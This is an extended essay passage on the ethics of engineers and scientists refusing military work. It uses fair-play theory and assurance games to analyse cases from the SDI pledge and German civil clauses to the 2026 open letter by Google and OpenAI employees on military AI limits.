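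Cullity's *Moral free riding* (1995) proposed a test to explain the difference. In one of its examples, elves repair a man's shoes very well overnight without being asked, then leave a bill. In another, all but one of the fishermen on a lake agree to stop polluting it and pay to clean it up, and the last one says he never asked for cleaner water. Cullity thought the man with the shoes could fairly refuse to pay but the fisherman could not. Requiring people to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price would make trade so inefficient that almost everyone would be poorer, whereas requiring them to share the cost of protecting livelihoods like the fishermen's would make them all better off.

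Under his test, it is unfair for people who benefit from a scheme to ignore what it requires of them in return if

1. they gain more from other people's participation than their own share would cost them;
2. it would not make practically everyone worse off if people had to meet all comparable demands; and
3. they are not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

Cullity excluded some benefits from the first condition. If the fish need a little of a chemical that is poisonous in large amounts, and the scheme bans it entirely, the fish survive only because some fishermen ignore the ban. The fishermen who obey it therefore cannot accuse the others of benefiting from their sacrifice. The third condition requires the refusal itself to express the objection. A gangster who cheats his partners in extortion treats them unfairly, even though extortion is wrong, because he is not cheating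 them in protest against it.

### Three refusers

Suppose a software engineer writes payroll programs because she refuses to work on weapons. American law requires her to pay taxes, which help fund defence, and the government keeps a register of young men for a possible draft, but no law requires anyone to work for a missile maker. She helps pay for defence without wanting to do the work herself, like a household that hires a night guard.

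Missile production depends partly on most engineers doing other work. If the country required weapons work of all its engineers, as a critic could argue it should, nobody would run the power stations, and the economy that pays for the missiles would collapse.

A pacifist who thinks it wrong to kill even in self-defence is harder to judge. If she withholds the part of her taxes that buys weapons, she refuses something the scheme does require. She might say she would rather live without an army. Cullity's fisherman similarly says he would rather nobody paid for the clean-up, but Cullity calls this preference irrational because the fisherman's livelihood depends on the fish. The pacifist knows the danger and accepts it because she thinks the means of avoiding it are wrong, so she is not mistaken about her own interests as the fisherman is.

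Her case therefore depends on whether pacifism is a legitimate objection. Cullity argues that someone with a legitimate objection claims no special privilege, because everybody else ought to refuse too. People who think pacifism is mistaken will conclude that she is treating her neighbours unfairly, however sincere she is. Arneson (2011) argues that a free rider need not have a bad motive. Taking someone's car without permission is wrong even if the taker doesn't mean to mistreat the owner, though the motive affects how much the taker is to blame.

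An engineer who builds radar but refuses to build autonomous weapons contributes more to defence than most citizens do. The free-rider charge against her must therefore be that she leaves the most troubling work to others and keeps a clear conscience while they protect her. The charge is fair if she privately hopes her colleagues will build the weapons, because she then relies on them to do what she excuses herself from doing. It is much weaker if she wants nobody to build them. And if she is right that such weapons would set off an arms race that endangers everyone, she may not benefit from that part of the defence effort at all. Cullity counts such harms against a scheme, as when a clean-up makes the water unsafe for a fisherman's family to drink. Anthropic, which supplied the military but kept its two limits, was in a similar position to the radar engineer.

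### The debt to the state

Karp and Zamiska (2025), in *The Technological Republic*, make the best-known recent case that engineers are free riders. They argue that Silicon Valley owes the country a debt, partly because of its history. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County, now the heart of Silicon Valley, produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first primitive personal computers possible, built equipment for spy satellites. The Air Force supported J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might think together.

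Karp and Zamiska also argue that today's engineers live under American protection but are "responsible for none of its costs", and that many have never met anyone who served in the military. They suspect that some avoid military work because they do not want to lose their friends' approval. If so, these engineers gain something by refusing, which makes them more like ordinary free riders.

The historical debt is the weaker part of the case. The government paid for its missiles and satellites and received them, and an engineer who graduated last year had no part in those contracts. That engineer's company may rely on the internet and satellite navigation, which grew out of military research, but so do farmers and taxi drivers, and most people repay such debts through their taxes. Karp and Zamiska also complain that medical breakthroughs and education reform had to wait while engineers built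 food delivery apps, so by their own account an engineer who designs hospital software is meeting part of the obligation.

The claim that engineers bear none of the burden is wrong about money, since engineers pay taxes and usually earn more than the average worker. It is more convincing about danger, but a well-paid programmer who writes targeting software in an office does not share a soldier's danger either. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), a critical review, opens by noting that the British upper classes suffered the heaviest losses in the First World War in proportion to their numbers. Universal national service, which Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026) calls for, would spread the danger more evenly than a software contract does.

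Other reviewers question who should decide what engineers owe. An Econlib reviewer asks whether a partnership between engineers and political leaders is the solution, and what role it would leave for everyone else. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, uses Adam Smith to argue that it is normal for people who pursue profit not to care about the nation, and that culture has to encourage them to use their wealth for its benefit. Cullity's principle also gives a company little scope to enforce an obligation itself. He thought the fishermen could fairly complain about the one who would not pay, but should leave any use of force to the police, because almost everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints. Similarly, Congress could require engineers to serve, but Palantir can only criticise them.

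Morgan-Knapp (2022), in *Fairness, Individuality, and Free Riding*, raises the more general worry that duties to contribute to shared schemes can force people to conform so much that it threatens their individuality.

Karp and Zamiska's remaining argument is that rivals will not hold back. According to the University of Technology Sydney's review, their book contrasts reluctant American firms with countries like China and Russia, which recruit their brightest people for national projects. Palantir says America's adversaries "will proceed." This may be too confident. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 computer specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year. They left for many reasons, including the draft, and many kept working for Russian companies from abroad. Still, their departure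 shows that a rival's engineers do not always do what their government wants.

An American engineer's refusal does not become unfair if no Chinese engineer ever refuses. Chinese engineers contribute nothing to American defence, so Americans who refuse take no advantage of them. A dangerous rival makes protection more valuable, which strengthens the case for paying taxes and for worrying about how refusal affects the risk of war.

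Karp and Zamiska also base the debt on the character of the state. They write that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the West's protection of individual rights against the government. A state that violates those rights would presumably have a weaker claim on its engineers. Rawls's principle is similar, since it applies only to just institutions. Engineers then have to judge what the state does with their work. Palantir resists this by separating the debate about a war from loyalty to the people who fight it. It says that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, "we should build it", and that the same goes for software. The separation works fairly well for rifles but much less well for software that could be used to watch the whole American population, because an engineer who refuses to build it may be defending the rights that Karp and Zamiska praise.

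### If everyone refused

If every engineer refused all military work, the country would soon have no working radar, and most of the refusers would regret it. So a person who refuses all military work but is glad to have the army's protection depends on other people not refusing. A pacifist does not depend on them in this way, because she would accept losing that protection.

Selective refusal does better on this test. If every American engineer refused to build autonomous weapons but accepted other military work, the armed forces would still have submarines, radar and piloted aircraft. The country would be in danger only if it could not defend itself without autonomous weapons. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it had other means of deterrence.

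Engineers also disagree about which weapons are wrong. Suppose there are ten weapons and 1,000 engineers, each of whom refuses to work on one. If their objections are spread evenly, each weapon still has 900 engineers willing to work on it. If they all object to the same weapon, nobody will build it. The result of the test therefore depends on whether they all refuse the same weapon or different ones.

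Some engineers may follow a third rule, which is to refuse as long as enough other people are willing to do the work. This recreates the best-shot problem, because each engineer can wait for another to step forward. If ten specialists could do an urgent job and each independently has a 20% chance of volunteering, the chance that nobody volunteers is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The rule works best when a shortage is easy to see and people can join in time, and worst for weapons that take years to design.

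The opposite rule, that engineers should build whatever their armed forces ask for, also fails when everyone follows it. Governments would always find chemists to make poison gas, and a government planning a war of conquest would get as much help from its engineers as its victims got from theirs. Limiting the rule to engineers in just countries avoids this result, but it requires letting engineers judge whether their own country is just.

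### Conscientious objectors

During the Vietnam War, US draft law exempted from combat men whose religious training and belief made them conscientiously opposed to "war in any form". The Supreme Court read this to include deeply held moral beliefs that were not conventionally religious. Objectors who were willing to join the military served in noncombatant roles, for example as medics. Those who were not had to do two years of civilian work that contributed to the nation's health, safety or interest, often in a hospital.

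Such *alternative service* partly answers the charge of free riding, because the objector gives up as much time as a soldier, though usually in much less danger. An engineer who turns down a missile contractor for a worse-paid job in flood protection makes a similar sacrifice voluntarily. Karp and Zamiska's complaint has more force against an engineer who leaves the contractor for a better-paid job in advertising.

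The exemption did not cover men who objected only to a particular war. Guy Gillette said he would fight in defence of the United States or in a United Nations peacekeeping operation, but he refused to serve in Vietnam because he thought the war unjust. Louis Negre, a Catholic, believed his faith required him to distinguish just wars from unjust ones. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against both men.

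Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion for the majority relied heavily on fairness. An objection to one war often involves political judgements and can change with events, so draft boards might decide similar cases differently. Marshall feared that if two men had the same objection, the more articulate, better educated or better advised one would win the exemption. The Court decided only that the Constitution allowed Congress to exempt only those who objected to all wars. It did not rule that selective objectors were wrong or that Congress could not have exempted them.

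In *Selective Conscientious Objection and the Gillette Decision* (1972), the philosopher David Malament argued that the ruling did not justify treating selective objectors differently from pacifists. Draft boards already had to judge pacifists' sincerity, which is also hard to prove. And a man who believes a particular war is mass murder faces much the same conflict as a pacifist when he is ordered to fight in it.

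Marshall's concern about fairness applies less to engineers. When a draft board excused one man, it had to send another, who might die in a war he had not chosen. The person who takes a job an engineer has refused usually applied for it and receives a salary. Engineers who refuse only certain projects also break no law.

The draft law exempted pacifists but not selective objectors, whereas selective refusers are easier to defend under the principle of fair play. An engineer who works on radar but refuses other military projects contributes more to defence than a pacifist does. The law's preference makes practical sense because a draft board can check a lifelong opposition to war more easily than an opinion about Vietnam. Engineers can reduce this difficulty by stating their limits in writing before a project begins, which also gives the employer time to find someone else.

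Marshall's worry about articulate objectors has a counterpart in the technology industry. A well-known AI researcher with offers from several companies can refuse a weapons project without risking much. A technician in a town where the missile plant is the only large employer may have the same doubts but end up doing the kind of work the researcher turned down.

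## What changes when many refuse together

Suppose a missile project needs 50 specialists in a country that has 200. If 150 of them refuse, the other 50 can still fill every post. Each further refusal leaves a post empty. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a fair answer to a refuser only while there are replacements left.

Outsiders also interpret a refusal differently when many people join it. If one physicist turns down a grant, people may see it as a private scruple, but if half a physics department does, a member of Congress may wonder whether the project can work. Governments sometimes write a widely shared refusal into a treaty, which then applies to rival countries too.

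The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in 1985 from a $1,000-a-day panel advising the Pentagon on missile defence. He admitted that his decision would not stop the programme. But if everyone who knew that the shield would be untrustworthy refused to work on it, he wrote, "there will be no program". *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the antiwar scientists' magazine *Science for the People*, reprints the remark. But each person who might refuse had to decide without knowing what the others would do.

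### Waiting for the others

Suppose two of the missile specialists both think the weapon is dangerous. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, and the other's payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other refuses | The other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| I refuse | 4 | 0 |
| I accept | 3 | 2 |

Two specialists are each offered work on a weapon. If both refuse, the project stalls, which is what both want most. A specialist who refuses alone loses a salary, and the weapon is built anyway. In this example, refusing is worth 4 to a specialist if the other also refuses and 0 if the other accepts, while accepting is worth 3 if the other refuses and 2 if the other accepts. If q is the chance that the other refuses, refusing is worth 4q on average and accepting is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Refusing is better only if q is above two-thirds.

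Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and it has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. If both specialists refuse, neither wants to switch, and the same is true if both accept. People who would all prefer to refuse can therefore keep building a weapon for years because each doubts that the others would refuse.

A conditional pledge can solve this problem. Each specialist could sign a paper that says "I will refuse if you sign too". If both sign, both get 4. If only one signs, the pledge lapses, both accept the work and both get 2, the same as without the pledge, so signing cannot leave either of them worse off. With a hundred specialists, the organisers could keep the names secret until, say, 70 had signed.

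The pledge is much weaker if the payoff for accepting while the other refuses is 5 instead of 3. Each person then does better by accepting, whether or not the other refuses, so each has a reason to sign and then break the promise. Mass refusal can create this temptation, because employers short of specialists raise salaries. A pledge that held among 70 people at the old salary might fail at double the salary unless those who broke it lost something, such as their colleagues' respect.

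In a larger group, the number who refuse can depend on a single person. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person would riot unprompted, a second would join after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead needs to see two rioters, only the first person riots. Similarly, there could be a mass refusal at one laboratory and a single resignation at another even if their staffs held almost identical opinions, so a small protest doesn't prove that few people share the protester's view.

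### The Star Wars pledge

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to invent a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, covered lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets. In 1984 the Pentagon set up an office to involve universities in the research.

In the summer of 1985, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme. By May 1986, about 3,700 university faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics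 departments. By early 1988, more than 7,000 people had signed in the United States and more than 12,000 worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Japan.

The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. In the first months of 1986, the Pentagon's university office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for about 10% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. SDI's university funding rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, adjusted for inflation. Thousands more people could therefore have refused without leaving any grant money unspent.

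The loss of quality is harder to measure. James Ionson, who ran the university office, said that most signers worked in fields unrelated to missile defence. He had been told to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, and when many of them declined he remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That may be true of testing mirrors, where efforts add up, but it is a poor rule for a search in which only the best idea counts. Engineers were more willing than physicists to take the money. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members had shown interest in SDI contracts. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had already signed the pledge.

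Congress was the pledge's real audience, and the budget figures in Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987) give a rough test of its influence there.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Approved by Congress | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 35% |

Congress cut the 1985 budget request by 19% before the pledge existed. The 1987 budget was the first to follow the organisers' announcement of 6,500 signatures. If Congress had cut that request by 22% again, the programme would have received about $0.7 billion more. The pledge can account for only part of that sum. In the same year, 49 senators complained that the budget was growing faster than the technology, a panel of programmers judged the necessary software almost impossible to write without errors, and the administration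 had asked for an unusually large increase. Even after the cuts, spending had more than doubled in two years.

Signers also gave up fairly little. An applicant lost about a one in ten chance of a grant, and an astronomer who would never have applied lost nothing. Legislators could still learn from the signatures that physicists doubted the project. Physics Today (1986) described a random telephone survey in which physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one, so the signers' view was widely shared in their field. A group formed to defend the programme had about 90 scientists that June.

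Researchers in government and industrial laboratories could not easily join the pledge. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories said that for them, a promise not to work on SDI "is the same as saying you want to quit your job". More than 2,100 of them instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

Both sides put pressure on individuals. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. On the other side, the director of an army laboratory ordered staff to stop all work with scientists who had separated themselves from the programme, then withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The Pentagon official in charge of research contracts said that professors were free to speak and he was "free not to give the money".

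Whether the cuts made the United States safer depends on what the shield would have done. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut argued on behalf of the organisers that space weapons would invite a first strike while offering only imaginary protection. But according to Physics Today, SDI had helped bring the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, into negotiations, and he offered large cuts in nuclear arsenals in exchange for limits on SDI. A critic could say the pledge weakened a bargaining chip, but Reagan insisted that SDI was not one and rejected the trade.

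The pledge was an active campaign for about three years. By 1988 its organisers described colleagues who had returned to their research and volunteers who had burned out. A similar pledge against biological and chemical weapons research, begun in September 1987, drew only several hundred signatures in its first two months.

### Institutions that refuse

A university or a national academy can keep a refusal going after the people who started it lose interest. The longest-running example is in Japan. The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949, had 210 members in 2017 and represented about 840,000 researchers. In 1950, out of remorse for scientists' part in the Second World War, it declared that Japanese scientists would never do research for war. It repeated the commitment in 1967, after news that the American military had helped pay for a conference of the Physical Society of Japan, according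 to The Japan Times (2017).

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began offering grants for basic research with possible defence uses. The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed the two earlier declarations and objected that ministry officials, instead of outside experts, supervised the projects. It asked each university to review such proposals for ethical and technical fitness, but did not forbid anyone to apply. It also asked the government to spend more on civilian research. Nishiyama (2021), in *Academic Research for Defense*, writes that the scheme's rules bar the ministry from restricting publication, classifying the results or letting its programme officers interfere in the research. These rules make the scheme freer than much military research elsewhere. The Council's objection still stands in part, since the ministry chooses projects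 that may help it develop equipment.

The ministry's counts suggest that the Council's position affected behaviour, though most of the fall in university applications came before its 2017 statement. Universities submitted 58 applications in 2015 and 23 in 2016, when the Council and many campuses were still debating the scheme. The number fell to 12 in 2018. By 2025, with more threatening neighbours and tighter university budgets, it had passed 100. Japanese companies and government institutes could apply throughout, so the refusal mainly changed who did the research. Japan may also have lost some ideas that only university scientists would have had.

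The Council's relations with the government had been poor since 2020, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the scholars it had nominated. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government said this would make the Council more independent. Opponents, including former presidents of the Council, objected that the prime minister would appoint its auditors and the committee that evaluates it.

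In West Germany's best-known refusal, 18 leading scientists declared in April 1957 that they would take no part in making or using atomic weapons. They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission. Science for the People later gave the protest too much credit by claiming that it had ended the government's bomb project. The country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and in 1958 its parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry American warheads.

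German universities later adopted *civil clauses*, rules that commit them to research for civilian purposes. The University of Bremen has had one since 1986, and the Technical University of Berlin renewed an older ban in 1991. According to *Zeitenwende?* (Rieck, 2024), a paper for a foundation close to the centre-right Christian Democrats, about 60 universities and colleges had such clauses by April 2024. Some states also wrote them into law, though Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia later repealed theirs.

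In an assurance game, a civil clause removes the doubt about what colleagues will do, because it applies to all of them. Such clauses have probably had little effect on German defence. Rieck, who opposes them, points out that most applied military research takes place in institutes outside the universities, which the clauses barely affect. The clauses also didn't keep out all military funding. In November 2013 it emerged that the Pentagon had paid for research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses, according to Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014).

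A civil clause also binds researchers who want to do military work, which is a form of Ruina's objection. Bavaria acted on that objection in 2024 with a law that forbids universities to adopt civil clauses. The law also directed universities to cooperate with the armed forces and made this mandatory whenever the state's science ministry found it necessary for national security. On 3 March 2026 the state's constitutional court struck down the obligation because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The ruling leaves open whether a federal law could impose the same obligation. The ban on civil clauses survived because the court found the challenge to it inadmissible, noting that no university had joined. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) gives the court's view that the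 ban enlarges individual freedom, since inventors may now offer results to the army. A Bavarian professor can still refuse military work but cannot rely on a civil clause to ensure that colleagues refuse too.

Elsewhere in Germany, the clauses are under gentler pressure. In April 2026 the German Rectors' Conference adopted *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026) on behalf of 272 universities. The paper advises universities whose clauses conflict with security research to openly discuss their values in a changed world.

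### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018, researchers whom nobody had asked to build anything threatened to boycott KAIST over its new defence centre. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit the university, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president gave the promise within days. By 9 April the 56 signatories had called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

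The small group succeeded quickly partly because its members gave up little by making the threat, while a university with global ambitions had a lot to lose. KAIST also gave up little by making its promise. It said at the time that it would continue to work with its partner, the arms company Hanwha, and would not stop its defence research (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*). In 2023 it opened a centre with another Hanwha company to develop self-driving technology for military vehicles. By July 2025 it was also running a centre for military swarms, whose research included combat alongside crewed vehicles and the interception of targets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*.

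None of this shows that KAIST broke its promise, since people may control the interceptors. But the signatories obtained no right to inspect the work, so they cannot easily tell whether it did. The boycott did not visibly weaken South Korea's armed forces, and nobody can name a weapon that it prevented.

### Giving up biological weapons

Biological weapons offer the clearest test of one-sided restraint, although the refusal came from a government rather than a group of scientists. The United States had built weapons armed with anthrax, Q fever and other agents. President Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States has had no offensive programme since, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

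The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when they proposed one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The American renunciation made the agreement easier to reach, because the United States no longer had a programme to defend in the negotiations.

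The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons work. Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. A British expert quoted in the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* said that later inspections provided evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. The convention has no inspection system, and one would be hard to design because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines and a weapons plant can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive.

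Critics of refusal can fairly conclude from this that a rival may use a shared rule as cover. The Soviet Union behaved like the rival in Richardson's arms race model that arms regardless of what the other side does. The assurance game assumes that each player can eventually see what the other chose, but for about fifteen years the United States could not clearly see what the Soviet Union had chosen.

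Defenders can reply that the American refusal did no detectable harm. The United States still had nuclear weapons, so refusing alone left it much better off than the 0 in the table, and it no longer risked leaks from its own weapons plants. The accident at Sverdlovsk harmed Soviet citizens. Almost every country has now joined the convention, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. The reply is weaker for weapons a country cannot do without, since refusing to build tanks while a neighbour secretly builds them could be disastrous.

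Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, also helped to expose the cheating when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. The Soviet Union could replace him, but it could not make the information secret again. A shared rule becomes somewhat easier to trust if insiders expect to be able to leave and speak, even where inspectors cannot verify compliance.

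### The joint letter of 2026

Google and OpenAI staff also faced an assurance problem in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing both companies to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees accused the government of exploiting each company's fear that its rival would yield. They argued that the tactic could succeed only while "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They asked the two companies' leaders to put aside their differences and hold the same two limits as Anthropic.

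The open letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signers giving their names. The total reached nearly 900 by 10 March and later approached 1,000. Staff of the rival companies also filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in court, which Fortune (2026) called an unusual show of solidarity.

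The letter failed in its main aim, since both companies signed contracts for classified work. OpenAI did so within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic, before most of the signatures had arrived. OpenAI says its contract contains similar limits, but no public evidence shows that staff opinion strengthened the wording.

The letter let employees see how many colleagues agreed with them, but the companies made the decision, and their payoffs may have been different. If each company preferred to win the contract while the other refused, learning the other's position could not have kept both refusing. Google also learned from OpenAI's announcement that it would have few allies if it refused.

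The signers did not promise to do anything if their leaders said no. A conditional pledge, such as "If 300 of the people who train these models sign, we will stop work on the classified versions", would have threatened the companies with a shortage of people they could not quickly replace, though the signers would have risked their jobs. Even 1,000 signers would be only about 0.5% of Google's roughly 190,000 employees, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven petition in 2018. Google has since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organising harder, according to Fortune.

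### Pledges across borders

The 2026 letter covered two American companies. Critics complain that refusal weakens only one side, and a pledge that included engineers in rival countries would answer them. The broadest pledge dates from July 2018, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of people from many countries signed it, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He later co-wrote the article defending Google's decision to drop its own ban on weapons work, which suggests that signing may do little to bind a person whose employer changes course.

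Chinese researchers can sign some such documents. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a leading computer scientist at Nanjing University, signed the KAIST letter, as did two professors in Hong Kong. In October 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured scientists, signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The KAIST letter criticised a South Korean university, and the superintelligence call was addressed to all governments. Neither required a Chinese signer to turn down work for the Chinese military.

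Refusing military work together in public would be much more dangerous in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the government does not tolerate independent political organising. No joint letter against military contracts by staff of a Chinese AI company is publicly known. Some engineers there may quietly avoid such work by choosing civilian jobs or moving abroad, but refusals that nobody sees cannot reassure Americans who are waiting for Chinese colleagues to act first.

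An American pledge that required enough Chinese engineers to sign first would therefore probably never take effect. A pledge that counted Chinese signatures without any way to check the signers' work would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments can sometimes give engineers assurances that engineers cannot give one another. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An engineer in either country who refuses to connect a model to a launch system can cite that agreement, although neither country can yet inspect the other's systems to check compliance.
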